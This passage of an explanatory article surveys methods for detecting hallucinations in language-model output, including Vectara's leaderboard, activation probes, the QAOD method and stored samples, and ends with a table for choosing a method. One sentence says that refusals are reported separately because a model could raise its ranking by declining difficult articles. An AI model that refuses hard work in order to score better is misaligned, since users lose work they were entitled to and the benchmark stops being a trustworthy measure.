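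The checker needs only the source text and its summary, so it can assess the summary years after the model that wrote it becomes unavailable. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announced an open-source version that users can run themselves.

Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% in the leaderboard's first results, published shortly after the model's release. The lowest rate was 3.3%, from the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and reports them separately, because a model could otherwise improve its ranking by declining the difficult articles.

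These rates measure whether a summary is faithful to the article, not whether it is true. A summary that repeats a wrong year from the article passes, while one that corrects the year from the model's own knowledge may fail. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* explains this choice by arguing that a checker that could judge any answer without a source would itself have to solve the hallucination problem, and would presumably need to be at least as large as the models it was checking.

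The checker's errors matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of unfaithful summaries but also flags 3% of faithful ones. For a model that is unfaithful 1% of the time, the measured rate would be 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by former Vectara staff, tries to reduce such errors by giving a language-model judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled in other models' responses to the same article. The judge agreed with human judgements notably more often than existing automatic methods did.

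#### Can a detector work from the text alone?

Wilson and Akrout built a detector that needs neither a source nor samples. An embedding model turns the text into a sequence of vectors, one per token. They fitted one set of equations to sequences from true text and another to sequences from hallucinated text, each predicting the next vector from the current one. If the equations fitted to hallucinated text predict a new text's vectors better, the detector flags it.

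The best version had an AUC-PR of 85.3 at finding false sentences in the GPT-3 biographies, where chance is 73.0. Wilson and Akrout report this as an improvement on SelfCheckGPT, but they compare it with the BERTScore variant (81.96), not the prompting variant (93.42). They also tested on only 32 of the 238 biographies, because they needed the other 206 to fit the equations.

The results varied greatly between datasets. With vectors from Llama-3, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and on false text) was 99.3% on a set of paired correct and hallucinated summaries but 65.6% on the biographies. Guessing would give 50%. This gap suggests that the detector may have learned how the hallucinated summaries were worded, rather than a general sign of falsehood. All these scores are also inflated, because they were reported at the thresholds that made them highest.

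### Detectors that read activations

A model's internal activations carry information about its uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to read it, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question once, and the researchers save its activations at one layer and one token.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy.
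3. They label the entropy high or low, using the cut-off that best separates the values into two groups.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the saved activations.

Training the probe requires many samples, but not the correct answers. Once trained, it needs only the activations from one answer. It could also predict whether entropy would be high or low from the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything.

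In one test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages. This suggests that the estimates track the model's uncertainty and not just the difficulty of the question.

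On new datasets, probes trained to predict semantic entropy found wrong answers better than probes trained on graded answers. Their average AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and answer length. They still did worse than drawing ten samples. Because they learn to predict semantic entropy, they should also miss errors that the model repeats every time.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to make probes trained on graded answers work better on new subjects. Their method, QAOD, takes a vector for the question, q, and one for the answer, a, from the model's activations, and removes the part of the answer vector that points in the same direction as the question:

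a⊥ = a − (a·q / ‖q‖²) q

If q is (1, 0) and a is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The idea is that the removed part mostly reflects the subject of the question, which varies by field.

The table gives AUROCs on BioASQ, the life-sciences dataset. SINdex is a self-consistency score that uses ten samples and no training. The other columns compare probes trained on BioASQ with probes trained only on general-knowledge questions. QAOD has two versions, and the table shows the better one in each setting.

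| Model | SINdex | SAPLMA, same subject | SAPLMA, new subject | QAOD, same subject | QAOD, new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA, the older probe, did little better than guessing on a subject it wasn't trained on. QAOD's accuracy dropped much less. When QAOD was trained and tested on the same subject, it was more accurate than checking ten samples on all four models. But on a new subject, sampling was slightly more accurate every time.

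These detectors rarely help check an answer when the original model is no longer available, because they need its activations. A user who has the weights to compute those activations can usually draw samples too, though a probe takes less computation. Without the weights, a probe helps only if the developer trained it while the model was available and either saved the activations or ran the probe on each answer and kept the score.

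### Saving samples in advance

The surest way to keep a self-consistency check possible is to draw the samples when the model writes the answer and store them with it. Anyone who later doubts a claim can then compare it with the samples.

In the earlier cost example, checking a ten-sentence answer with 20 samples cost about 68 times as much as the answer itself. Generating the samples accounts for 20 of that 68, which the developer has to pay immediately. The other 48 is for the comparisons, which are needed only for answers that someone decides to check. With five samples, the immediate cost falls to five times the cost of the answer. Storing 20 samples of 230 tokens takes roughly 18 kilobytes. A developer who can't afford to generate samples for every answer could do so for only medical or legal ones.

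Samples saved from a model can still be used for checking after the model is retired. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-3 that wrote the biographies, so nobody can draw new samples from it. But the dataset includes the original 20 samples for each biography, and Sawczyn and colleagues used them in 2025 to test a method that didn't exist when GPT-3 was running.

Sawczyn and colleagues had more trouble with a second dataset, FAVA, which has human labels but came without samples. Some of its texts were written by gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of GPT-3.5 that was no longer available, so they drew the samples from a later version. For those texts, the test therefore measures agreement between two versions of a model. They published the new samples as FavaMultiSamples, so later researchers can at least use the same ones.

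A user who has only stored samples can't draw more for a borderline claim or change the temperature. Methods that put new questions to the model, such as SAC3 and the version of semantic entropy for long texts, won't work unless the developer also ran those questions when collecting the samples.

### Choosing a method

A user who has a trustworthy source should generally check the answer against it first, even if the original model is still available, because a source can expose errors that the model always repeats. Without a source, the choice of check depends on which records remain from when the model answered.

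| What the checker has | Methods available | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Asking a strong model to mark errors; a detector trained on graded text | Another model's opinion, or resemblance to earlier false text |
| The text and the original question | Samples from a verifier; a second model's confidence in its own answer | Agreement between models, or the difficulty of the question |
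| The text and sources | SelfCheckGPT's prompting or entailment variant with the source in place of samples; a trained checker such as HHEM | Support from the source |
| The text and stored samples | SelfCheckGPT, FactSelfCheck, discrete semantic entropy, mean pairwise distance | The original model's consistency |
| API access to the original model, with the original input | The same scores with new samples; SAC3's reworded questions | The original model's consistency, including across wordings |
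| The original model's weights, with the original input | All of the API methods; token probabilities; semantic entropy probes and other activation-based detectors | The original model's consistency, or signs of error in its internal state |
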